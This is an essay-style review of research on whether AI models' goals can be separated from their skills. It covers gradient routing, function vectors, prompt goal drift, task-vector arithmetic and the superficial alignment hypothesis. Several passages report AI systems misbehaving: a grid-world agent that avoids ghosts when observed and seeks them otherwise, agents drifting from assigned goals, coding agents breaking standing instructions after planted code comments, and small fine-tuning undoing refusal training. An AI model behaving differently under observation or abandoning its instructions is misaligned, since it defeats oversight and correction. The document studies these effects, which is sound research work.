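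Limited resources may also encourage modules. Clune, Mouret and Lipson, in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), found that networks became modular when they were evolved for performance with a penalty for each connection, but not when they were evolved for performance alone. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation appeared mainly when resources were tight, and only when the environment had features that a network could usefully process separately. Large language models learn from very varied text, which these findings suggest should favour modules, but their training usually includes no explicit penalty for connections between distant parts.

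### Choosing where a network learns

Developers can also control where a network learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets each training example affect only chosen parts of a network. The network processes the example as usual, but when the training program works backwards to calculate the updates, a mask blocks them from reaching the other parts.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small group of neurons in a 700-million-parameter language model using 20 words and word fragments related to virology, then deleted those neurons. The model got worse at predicting text about dangerous biology, even when they excluded the 20 terms from the score. They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen neurons learn features that help with related text, training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn them.

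The deletion also damaged other abilities. The model's prediction error rose by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on the biology text. After a short round of repair on ordinary text and an attempt to restore the lost knowledge with two examples, those increases shrank to 0.03 and 0.18. The knowledge was therefore partly separate, but the rest of the network depended on the deleted neurons.

Later methods deal with this dependence during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes switching off the chosen weights whenever the model trains on ordinary data, so the model learns to work without them. The method also blocks updates to individual weights directly, because Cloud and colleagues' masks could let some unwanted knowledge into other weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models. Hazardous examples update only a few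 designated experts and the routers, while the original experts train on ordinary text without the designated experts. The hazardous knowledge already in the original experts then fades.

Cloud and colleagues came closest to separating goals in a small grid world with two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. They wanted an agent that went to diamonds, but they could see which square it had reached in only some episodes. The agent had two experts, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a gate that set how much each influenced its moves. When the researchers could see which kind of square the agent had reached, they updated only the expert for that kind. In the other episodes, they trained the whole network normally.

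After training, the researchers turned off the ghost expert. With only 5% of the squares labeled, the resulting agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could see them and to seek nearby ghosts when the researchers couldn't.

Each expert received the full state of the world, so each could learn its own way to reach its own kind of square. Removing the ghost expert may have removed both a goal and the skill for reaching it, much as removing a region of the lamprey's brain would remove both a behaviour and its motivation. Cloud and colleagues did not test whether the diamond expert could be directed to anything else.

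### From separate skills to a separate objective

Nearly all of these experiments look for divisions between skills or kinds of knowledge, which would not show that a network has an objective separate from its skills. For example, a robot could have distinct modules for walking, climbing stairs and opening doors, each with a built-in preference for moving towards the exit. Its ability to climb stairs could be removed without affecting the other skills, but sending it somewhere else would require changing all three modules. A network could also have skills that are thoroughly mixed together and a target that depends on a few weights.

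The usual methods could miss either arrangement because they define a function by performance on a task, and doing a task well takes both an aim and the ability to achieve it. A mask for "going to the cheese" would keep the weights for both. A more informative experiment would compare the weights an agent needs to pursue its reward with those it needs to predict where each corridor leads. If a small set of weights mattered only for pursuit, and changing them sent the agent elsewhere but left its predictions accurate, the agent would have a division between objective and knowledge, not just between two skills.

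## Do goals given in prompts show that skill can be pointed anywhere?

A user can give a language model a new goal by typing an instruction, without searching through its weights or activations. With the same weights, the model can write a program, argue for or against a new tax, or play a game to win or to lose. This seems to be strong evidence that goals and capabilities are separable, since knowledge that serves so many goals cannot be specific to any one of them.

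Some of these examples are better evidence than others. Arguing both sides of a question draws on the same facts each time, so those facts must be available for opposite purposes. Losing at chess on purpose is much weaker evidence, because anyone can lose by giving pieces away. Forcing an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate would be stronger evidence, because it takes at least as much foresight as winning.

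### The instruction and the disposition to follow it

An instruction in a prompt is an input, like the target given to an agent with a goal input, so it is easy to replace. But something in the weights makes the model act on instructions, refuse some of them, and favour certain values when instructions leave room for choice. A prompt cannot supply this disposition, because prompts have their effect through it. Even the instruction "from now on, ignore all instructions" works only if the model is already disposed to follow instructions.

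*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested which goal language models pursue when their instructions conflict. The models ran a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, told them to maximise profit, and a user message then asked for the lowest possible emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini pursued profit in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user. All the models received the same two goals, so the difference came from the models themselves. Anyone can change the goals in a prompt, but this doesn't change whether a model ranks developers above users.

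### What an instruction becomes inside the model

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced how a model picks up a task from a few examples, such as "hot, cold; big, small". They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Their method had four steps:

1. Give the model correct examples of a task and record each head's average output just before the answer.
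2. Give it examples with shuffled answers, which no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Choose the heads with the largest effects across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for one task.

The sum is the task's function vector:

v(task) = sum over chosen heads of (head's average output on that task)

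GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered 5.5% of questions correctly across six tasks when the prompt contained no examples. Adding the function vector to its activations at one layer raised this to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector could elicit.

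The vector probably contains little of the skill. It had strong effects in the early and middle layers and very weak ones in the late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers carry out. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that similar vectors worked best on tasks that models could already do fairly well without examples.

In GPT-J, the same 10 of 448 heads were used for every task, and only their outputs differed. This is closer to a goal slot than anything in the Craftax agent, where the researcher found no common set of weights that could specify any goal. However, giving a word's opposite is a routine, not an aim that a system would pursue by different means as circumstances changed. A function vector might only select a routine from a long list, although Todd and colleagues found that adding vectors sometimes made the model perform a combined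 task, so the vectors probably have more structure than a list.

### One task, several vectors

If a function vector represented a task in the abstract, it should work however someone presents the task. Rewording makes little difference. Todd and colleagues' vector for opposites worked in ordinary sentences. Nadaf tested 4,032 pairs of differently worded prompts on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one Llama model, using a vector with a different wording lowered performance by less than 10 percentage points on the tasks where steering worked best. Nadaf reported the best result over many layers and steering strengths, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

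Larger changes in prompt format have larger effects. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors taken from open-ended questions were nearly unrelated to those taken from multiple-choice questions about the same relation. They also built "concept vectors" from a different set of attention heads, chosen because their outputs depended on the relation, not the format. The table shows which continuation each vector for opposites favoured most when Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty".

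| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French examples | Start of a French word for "sweet", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The model therefore has a fairly abstract representation of "opposite", but the heads that contribute most to the answer represent the relation together with the form of the question. Concept vectors generally had weaker effects than function vectors from the matching format, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. These results give the entangled view some support, even for goals given as instructions.

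Instructions and examples also work through partly different heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the 20 most influential heads for each and found that only 4 to 7 were the same. They also used function vectors from models trained to follow instructions to steer versions without that training. Those versions must already have been able to do the tasks, so the training had apparently improved the models' ability to work out the task from an instruction. This supports the distinction between a disposition to follow instructions and the skills needed to carry them out.

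### Pursuing a goal in a maze

In maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a goal in its prompt that took many steps to reach. The model chose one of the best available moves 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just repeating a fixed route. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

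The model was less focused on its goal when a key had no use. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. This may be partly because the prompt had explained how keys and doors work.

Arghal and colleagues reconstructed the maze from the model's activations with 75% accuracy before the model reasoned, but only 60% afterwards. Their accuracy at predicting the next move from the activations rose from 42% to 66% over the same period. The model may turn information about the target into a decision as it reasons, much as information about the target and the move merges near the output of the cheese-seeking agent.

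Attempts to redirect the model by overwriting the activations in any one of three layers changed its chosen action in 0 of 456 runs, even though the new activations came from a maze where every best move was different.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in one fixed maze with a key and a door. From its activations, they estimated how likely it thought each possible situation was. From its past moves, they estimated how much it valued each situation. They then calculated

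belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

where both expectations use the estimated beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the model's position became harder to read from its activations. Its moves seemed to fit its beliefs and values better without any sharper picture of the maze. But the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, and random guessing would get 25%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. The model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way, then walked into the wall.

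Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's next move while it was reasoning.

| Change | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence recommending the second-choice move, when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7 | 100% |
| Add the same sentence when that probability was at least 0.95 | 62.5% |
| Replace all activations at one layer for the last 12 tokens of reasoning | 20.8% |
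| Add a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |

### What a failed edit can show

The targeted direction worked no better than a random one, so it gave no useful control over the move at that place and strength. Okcu and colleagues point out that the model may still use the information there. They had no direction known to steer this model, so they could not check whether their method could detect an effect. The result also does not show that the model's goal is inseparable from its skills, because the direction represented a move, not a goal.

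The result of 0 in 456 is more precise. If the runs were independent, the true success rate for those edits is probably below 1%. But editing a single layer may not be enough, because other layers can still use the original information. Overwriting every layer did work, but doing this to the tokens that describe the maze is almost the same as giving the model a different maze.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) describe an edit that failed because it was too narrow. They had a small Llama model infer a task from five examples. A classifier could identify the task perfectly from the activations at the end of the last example, but overwriting those activations at any of 28 layers never made the model switch tasks. Erasing them didn't hurt its performance either, so the other examples evidently supplied the same information. When Cheng and Zhang overwrote all the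 examples at once, the model switched in up to 96% of trials for the best pair of tasks. The average over 56 pairs was only 17%, so even the wider edit was far from a general way to assign tasks.

An activation's position in the prompt also matters. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, could identify the task from activations throughout a prompt. But when they copied activations into a prompt without examples, the model reliably did the task only if the activations came from certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. Even activations from those tokens did not work well for counting tasks, which may require the model to keep track of several things at once.

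Researchers may also be able to change a goal that they cannot read. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf's vectors produced right answers that a standard method could not detect in the model's intermediate layers, although a more flexible probe could detect them in five of the 10. A failed edit is better evidence against a separate goal if similar edits succeed elsewhere in the same model and researchers have tried several layers, positions and strengths.

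### Keeping to an assigned goal

Over a long task, the original instruction becomes a small part of what a model reads. The model also reads messages from other people and a record of its own actions, which may favour a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced the investment simulation to measure this goal drift. They sent the fund manager news and complaints that favoured the competing goal, but never directly ordered it to switch goals. All four models, released in 2024, drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, keeping to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

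Menon and colleagues repeated the test on newer models with a simpler score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

A score of 0 means all the money is in stocks that suit the assigned goal, and 1 means none of it is. Apart from small fluctuations, the newer models scored 0 throughout 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they decided the order in which a hospital saw its patients.

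In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 rounds without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. When models kept the old goal, the record of past actions influenced them more than the new instruction did. Replacing one sentence therefore did not always redirect a model, even though the goal was entirely in its input.

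Values in the weights can also make a model drift from a goal given in its prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing instruction and a series of 12 programming jobs. In one experiment, the instruction was to export customer records without making them anonymous. GPT-5 mini complied until the researchers added comments to the code urging it to protect privacy, and then it broke the instruction almost every time. When the instruction was instead to make the records anonymous and the comments urged against it, the model almost never gave up privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy when the comments urged it to.

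These results suggest that a prompt's control lasts longer when its goal agrees with values the model already has. The experiments covered only three pairs of values, with ten runs for each condition. Some comments may also have been more persuasive than others, since a warning from a regulator is a better reason to ignore an instruction than a complaint about less accurate data.

Without such conflicts, current models can hold a goal for a very long time. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 build three-dimensional video games from written specifications. A game took about 1,000 calls to the model on average, and the longest took 14,407. The agents rarely lost track of the goal, but even the best scored only 64.7 out of 100 for meeting the specification, so their main difficulty was building the game.

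### Practice at many aims

A model given a goal may lack the skill to reach it, even when the goal is familiar. When Arghal and colleagues hid the parts of a maze that the agent had not yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but still retraced its steps and went towards dead ends. It reasoned mainly about the next step and neglected what it had already tried. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems, and that practice in mathematics and programming does not carry over to mazes.

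A model may also fail to make full use of skills it has, as most did in Everitt and colleagues' block-building tests.

Pretraining, in which a language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, may explain both the flexibility and its limits. The text comes from people who were trying to teach, sell, comfort, deceive or win an argument. Working out what an author is trying to do makes the next words easier to predict. Aims vary from author to author, while the language and the facts about the world stay largely the same. Pretraining would then resemble training an agent that is given its goal as an input, with the earlier text indicating the goal.

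This account fits much of the evidence. Models readily take on aims that are common in human writing and can do badly at tasks that people seldom describe step by step. However, predicting what someone with a goal will do is different from pursuing that goal as well as possible. A model that continues the record of a poor chess player's game should predict poor moves, even if it could find better ones. Later training that rewards success pushes models toward using all their skill.

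If this account is right, the flexibility of language models and of agents with a goal input is weak evidence about an agent trained on one reward. It may also be weak evidence about the disposition to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Developers train a model on many different tasks but usually reward much the same standards of conduct throughout, so the model gets far less practice applying its skills under different standards.

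## Can goals be added to and subtracted from the weights?

Further training can replace a model's disposition to follow instructions, which a prompt cannot do, and it does so by changing the weights. If one set of weight changes encoded a goal and another encoded a skill, a developer could give a model a new goal by adding and subtracting these changes.

### Arithmetic with training

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

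τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original + λτ

Here θ stands for all the weights and λ sets how much of the change to apply. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction. They tried three operations:

- addition, τ_A + τ_B, for a model that does both tasks;
- negation, −τ_A, to make a model worse at task A and leave its other abilities alone;
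- analogy, τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), for a new task that relates to C as B relates to A.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gave a vector for each task. Models made by adding two of these vectors to the original weights kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of models specialised for each task. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%. However, the largest CLIP model already had about 69% of the specialised accuracy before any fine-tuning (64.8%, compared with 94.0% after it).

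Subtracting a task's vector from the same model cut its accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by as much but left accuracy on the task at 60.9%.

An experiment on the language model GPT-2 Large is more relevant to goals. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The subtraction mostly changed what the model tended to write and had little effect on how well it could write. But this tendency may consist of many small habits of word choice, and the experiment gives no evidence that the model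 pursued toxicity by different means in different circumstances.

The analogies were less impressive. Ilharco and colleagues wanted a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive, using labelled reviews from Amazon and unlabelled text from both sites:

τ(Yelp sentiment) = τ(Amazon sentiment) + [τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)]

The same sum equals τ(Yelp text) plus the difference between the two Amazon vectors. That difference would be what a model needs to judge reviews instead of predicting their words, with its knowledge of Amazon cancelled out. This comes close to separating a task from its subject matter. But the Amazon sentiment vector already worked well on Yelp by itself, and the analogy improved accuracy there by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

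### When two vectors interfere

Networks are not linear, so adding two changes to the weights need not produce both effects. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the condition under which it does weight disentanglement. For two tasks, it requires that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) =

- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x is an input from task 1;
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) if x is an input from task 2;
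- f(x; θ₀) for any other input.

f(x; θ) is the network's output for input x with weights θ, θ₀ is the original weights, and α₁ and α₂ are scaling factors. Each vector may change the output only on its own task's inputs. To measure how far a network departs from this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues count how often adding the second vector changes a prediction on the first task, and vice versa.

Consider a model with two weights, both 0 at the start, and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Tasks A and B have one input each. The right output is 2 for A and −2 for B. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the input, which gives these vectors:

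| Inputs for A and B | τ_A | τ_B | Sum | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | (2, −2) | 2 | −2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the inputs don't overlap and addition works perfectly. In the second row, they do overlap, so each vector changes the output for the other task. Rescaling the sum cannot fix task B, because its output is 0 and any multiple of 0 is 0. The weights (2, −4) would get both tasks right, so one network may still be able to do both tasks when addition fails. Subtraction has the same problem. Subtracting τ_A from (2, −4) leaves (0, −4), which removes A as intended but changes the output for B from −2 to −4.

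Overlap is the only source of interference in a linear model. In an ordinary network, the first vector can also change how the network responds to the second. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed this second source by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its original weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is how much the output changes for a slight change in each weight. The table shows the results of adding all eight vectors to one of the smaller CLIP models.

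| Method | Average accuracy | Share of single-task accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Linear approximation made after fine-tuning | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Linear approximation made before fine-tuning | 76.5% | 85.4% |

The second method kept a larger share of the model's single-task performance, but that performance was lower to start with. Fine-tuning had relied on the network's nonlinear behaviour, so discarding that behaviour afterwards made the model clearly worse at each individual task. Fine-tuning the linear version directly produced vectors that suited it, and most of that loss disappeared.

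Pretraining seems to make the vectors compatible. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the same CLIP design from random weights, it scored 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, consider a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for combining models. Fine-tuning from that shared point usually changes the weights only slightly, and each hidden unit roughly keeps its role.

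Pretraining also supplies most of the ability. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, found weight disentanglement in image models trained without text. But adding eight task vectors typically raised accuracy only 2 to 3 points above what the unchanged pretrained network achieved with a new final layer trained for each task.

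Being able to add changes to the weights without them interfering with each other is weak evidence that goals are separable from skills. Weight disentanglement concerns tasks with different inputs, such as photographs of cars and handwritten digits. A giant table of maze moves would satisfy it perfectly, because rewriting the entries for one maze doesn't affect the others, so a system with only situation-specific responses could pass this test. Changing a goal should instead alter what a system does with the same inputs, across many of its skills.

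### Removing a robot's skill

Robots are a harder test than image classifiers because an error at one step changes everything the robot sees afterwards. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that followed written instructions and had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, they made a vector from a model fine-tuned on that skill alone, subtracted it from the ten-skill model, and tested all ten skills.

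Subtraction selectively suppressed five of the ten skills. Success at the target skill fell to 4.0% on average, while success at the other skills averaged 57.3%. The 4.0% figure is low partly by definition, since Wang and colleagues counted a skill as suppressed only if its success rate fell to 20% or less. Subtraction failed to suppress three other skills, two of which stayed at 100%. For the remaining two, it destroyed the target skill and all the others.

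They then adjusted the strength of each subtraction and tested the five suppressible skills from new starting positions. The robot failed all 20 attempts at each target skill. It kept 52% of its success at the other skills on average, with a range from 4% to 78%. Every subtraction badly damaged at least one unrelated skill. When two vectors were subtracted together, success at the remaining skills fell to 10%, and with three or more the robot could do nothing.

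The vectors were almost at right angles to one another. Tasks can still interfere in this case, because interference depends on how each vector changes the model's output on the other task's inputs. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, and both change the toy model's output for the input (1, 0). Many researchers take right angles as a sign that tasks will not interfere, but Wang and colleagues found that the damage varied greatly between four groups of tasks with nearly the same average angle.

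In groups where tasks shared movements, suppressing one skill usually ruined the others. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because the vectors contained parts of the movements themselves. If a vector held only the goal of picking up one object, subtracting it should not stop the robot from picking up another.

The drawer skill gives some evidence for the opposite view. Subtracting its vector only from the part of the model that interprets images and instructions suppressed the skill as much as subtracting it from the whole model. Subtracting it only from the part that produces movements left success at 80%. After the full subtraction, 250 steps of training restored success to 85%, while a model that had never learned to open the drawer was still at 0%. Much of the skill evidently survived the subtraction, which may mainly have stopped the instruction from triggering it. The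 retraining result comes from one skill and one training run.

### Traits and the habit of following instructions

Some vectors are meant to change how a model behaves across many tasks. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogues that expressed a high or low level of one of five personality traits. They interviewed the edited models with a standard personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

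Adding more of a vector strengthened its trait fairly steadily. Agreeableness scores, for example, could range from 1.1 to 4.9 while performance on a general instruction-following test remained stable. Vectors made from English dialogues also changed the traits of Korean and Chinese models with the same ancestor. A disposition in the weights can therefore apply across languages, and changing it can leave other abilities largely intact.

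Subtraction gave less consistent results. The original model scored 2.80 for extraversion. Subtracting the high-extraversion vector lowered this to 1.35. Subtracting the low-extraversion vector should have raised it, but lowered it slightly, to 2.75. In the figures Sun and colleagues report, subtracting the low-trait vector lowered the score for all five traits, though always by less than subtracting the high-trait vector did. Their text says instead that subtracting low-trait vectors raised the scores.

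Both vectors probably contain a general tendency to talk like a person. After subtraction, some models answered that, as AIs, they had no feelings. Call the shared part c and the part specific to extraversion e, so that

high vector = c + e

low vector = c − e

Subtracting the high vector changed the score by −1.45, and subtracting the low vector changed it by −0.05. If the effects add up, removing c, the part the two vectors share, lowered the score by 0.75. Removing e, the part specific to extraversion, lowered it by another 0.70, and adding e raised it by the same amount. About half the effect of subtracting the high vector was therefore not specific to extraversion. Subtracting the low vector from the high one would cancel c and leave 2e.

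Even a pure trait vector would not necessarily encode a goal. Interview answers show how a model describes itself but provide little evidence about what it would try to bring about.

The disposition to follow instructions has more influence on what a model does. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer it to a model that reasoned well but often ignored requirements such as a length limit. They added the vector from a related, instruction-trained model to the reasoning model.

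| Model | Instruction following | Reasoning and general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Instruction-trained model | 52.9 | 43.3 |
| Plain addition | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| Corrected addition | 48.1 | 55.6 |

Plain addition improved instruction following a little but weakened reasoning somewhat. In 6.4% of its outputs, the merged model also left out the marker that separates its reasoning from its answer, although the two models' vectors were nearly at right angles here too. To correct this, Huang and colleagues removed the part of the vector that would have changed how the network processed these markers, then strengthened the rest in the parts of the network where attention to instructions was strongest. The corrected model never left out the marker.

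The corrected result suggests that a disposition learned in one model can direct skills learned in another. It supports the separable view better than adding image tasks does, because instruction following affects how a model uses its other abilities. But the transfer was partial, and the rise in reasoning scores means the vector changed more than the model's tendency to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues suspect that following instructions more closely also improved the model's reasoning.

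### An objective, a skill or both

A vector for classifying cars combines a skill with an objective. It may help the network distinguish between car models, and it may also make the network classify cars by model. If subtracting the vector lowers accuracy, the network could have lost either the skill or the objective. A vector from narrow training data can also have broad effects, because fine-tuning on a few kinds of bad example can cause broad bad behaviour, known as emergent misalignment.

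Training copies of one model on different rewards gets closer to isolating the objective. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to walk under two rewards, one that counted only speed and one that also penalised forceful movements. Models built from weighted averages of the two sets of weights could still walk, and they traded speed against effort better than a straight line between the two original models' scores would predict. The two sets of weights therefore seem to differ more in priorities than in the ability to walk. But both rewards favoured walking fast, so the two goals were far from opposite.

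Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained copies of a language model on three pairs of opposite preferences: answers that a child could follow or that only a specialist could, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. They then averaged the weights of three copies, one from each pair. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the merged models won 55% of the time on average against five other methods. This shows that averaging weights can combine preferences from different pairs, but none of the merges contrasted the two copies within a pair to separate what they shared from what they did not.

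A fuller test would train one skill under opposed objectives. For example, one copy of a model could learn to win at chess and another to force its opponent to win. The arithmetic is the same as for extraversion:

s = (τ_win + τ_lose) / 2

g = (τ_win − τ_lose) / 2

If the separable view is right, s should hold most of what both players learned about chess, and g should hold the objective. The split itself is not evidence for this, because any two vectors can be split this way, and subtracting 2g from the winning player gives the losing player by definition. Testing the view requires using s and g in new ways. Adding s to the original model should make it better at predicting where moves lead, without giving it a preference for winning or losing. Subtracting 2g from a model trained to win at draughts should make it lose deliberately and skilfully. If it merely played badly, g would contain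 habits specific to chess.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, ran a small experiment with part of this design. They trained networks to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even. In the first dataset, odd digits were usually one colour and even digits another, and in the second the colours were reversed. Adding the task vectors from the two datasets worked badly, giving 79.5% accuracy on the first dataset and 62.5% on the second. Subtracting the second vector from the model trained on the first dataset gave 94.2% accuracy on the first and 5.0% on the second.

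A network that had lost the ability to do the second task would score about 50% by guessing, and one network did score 50.3% when the second dataset's colours were unrelated to the answers. A score of 5.0% means the network still responded to something informative but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The two scores add up to almost 100%, as they would if the network judged mainly by colour. In this respect it resembles the agent that minimises its reward, whose behaviour depends on the same information as that of an agent that maximises it.

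But Li and colleagues reversed the colours and kept the objective the same, because both networks learned to classify digits as odd or even. A closer match to the chess test would keep the colours the same, reward one network for right answers and the other for wrong ones, and then try the difference between their vectors on a task unrelated to digits.

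## Do value changes after small fine-tuning show a thin layer of values?

Developers train language models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training can undo much of the effect. Afterwards the model usually writes, calculates and programs about as well as before. Many people infer that its values were a thin layer, separate from the skills underneath. They reason that so little training could not have reversed the values otherwise.

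The size of the change does not support this conclusion by itself. A one-line setting can switch a computer program's menus from English to French, although the French text fills dozens of files. Three readings of the evidence are therefore possible:

- On the thin-layer reading, a small part of the network contains the values, and fine-tuning rewrites that part.
- On the selector reading, the network stores many dispositions throughout its weights, and fine-tuning changes which of them is active.
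- On the entangled reading, values and skills share weights, so changing the values also changes some skills, even if a crude test misses it.

| Reading | Reversing the values | Relearning them afterwards | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin layer | Quick | About as slow as the first time, if reversal overwrote the layer | Almost none |
| Selector | Quick, between stored dispositions | Quick, because the disposition stayed in the weights | Few, if the stored dispositions stay intact |
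| Entangled | Slow, or quick with damage to skills | Depends on how much of the old solution survived | Losses in skills that use the same weights |

The thin-layer and selector readings differ most in what they predict for unfamiliar values. Suppose a developer trained a model to favour whichever party in a dispute has the longer name. On the thin-layer reading, the model should learn this rule as readily as a rule favouring the poorer party. On the selector reading, it should learn the longer-name rule less readily, because few authors have held such a value and the network is unlikely to have stored it. Values would then be separable only over a limited range, as in a network that switches between memorised policies.

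### Adapting a model with very little information

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. On 300 new prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

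Only 13 of the training examples showed the model how to turn down a harmful request. After training, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. This is a small test of one kind of behavior, and most of the study concerned helpfulness and style.

Later training can also add more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) compared fine-tuning on 1,000 general examples like those in *LIMA* with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The task-specific examples gave much better results on those tasks.

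The dispute was hard to settle while nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offered a definition based on program length:

C(T at score δ | θ) = min over programs P of [length of P, if P with access to θ scores at least δ on T]

T is a task, δ is a target score, and θ is the model's weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program if it can use a pretrained model, but a very long one otherwise.

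Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and used their lengths as upper limits. Some programs contained compressed training examples, some a small set of extra weights, and others a compressed prompt. On their own, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The last gains could require much longer programs. A 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving only when the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model's own weights.

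After the models' developers trained them further, much shorter programs were enough to reach the best scores. That training included examples of the same mathematics problems, which may explain part of the effect.

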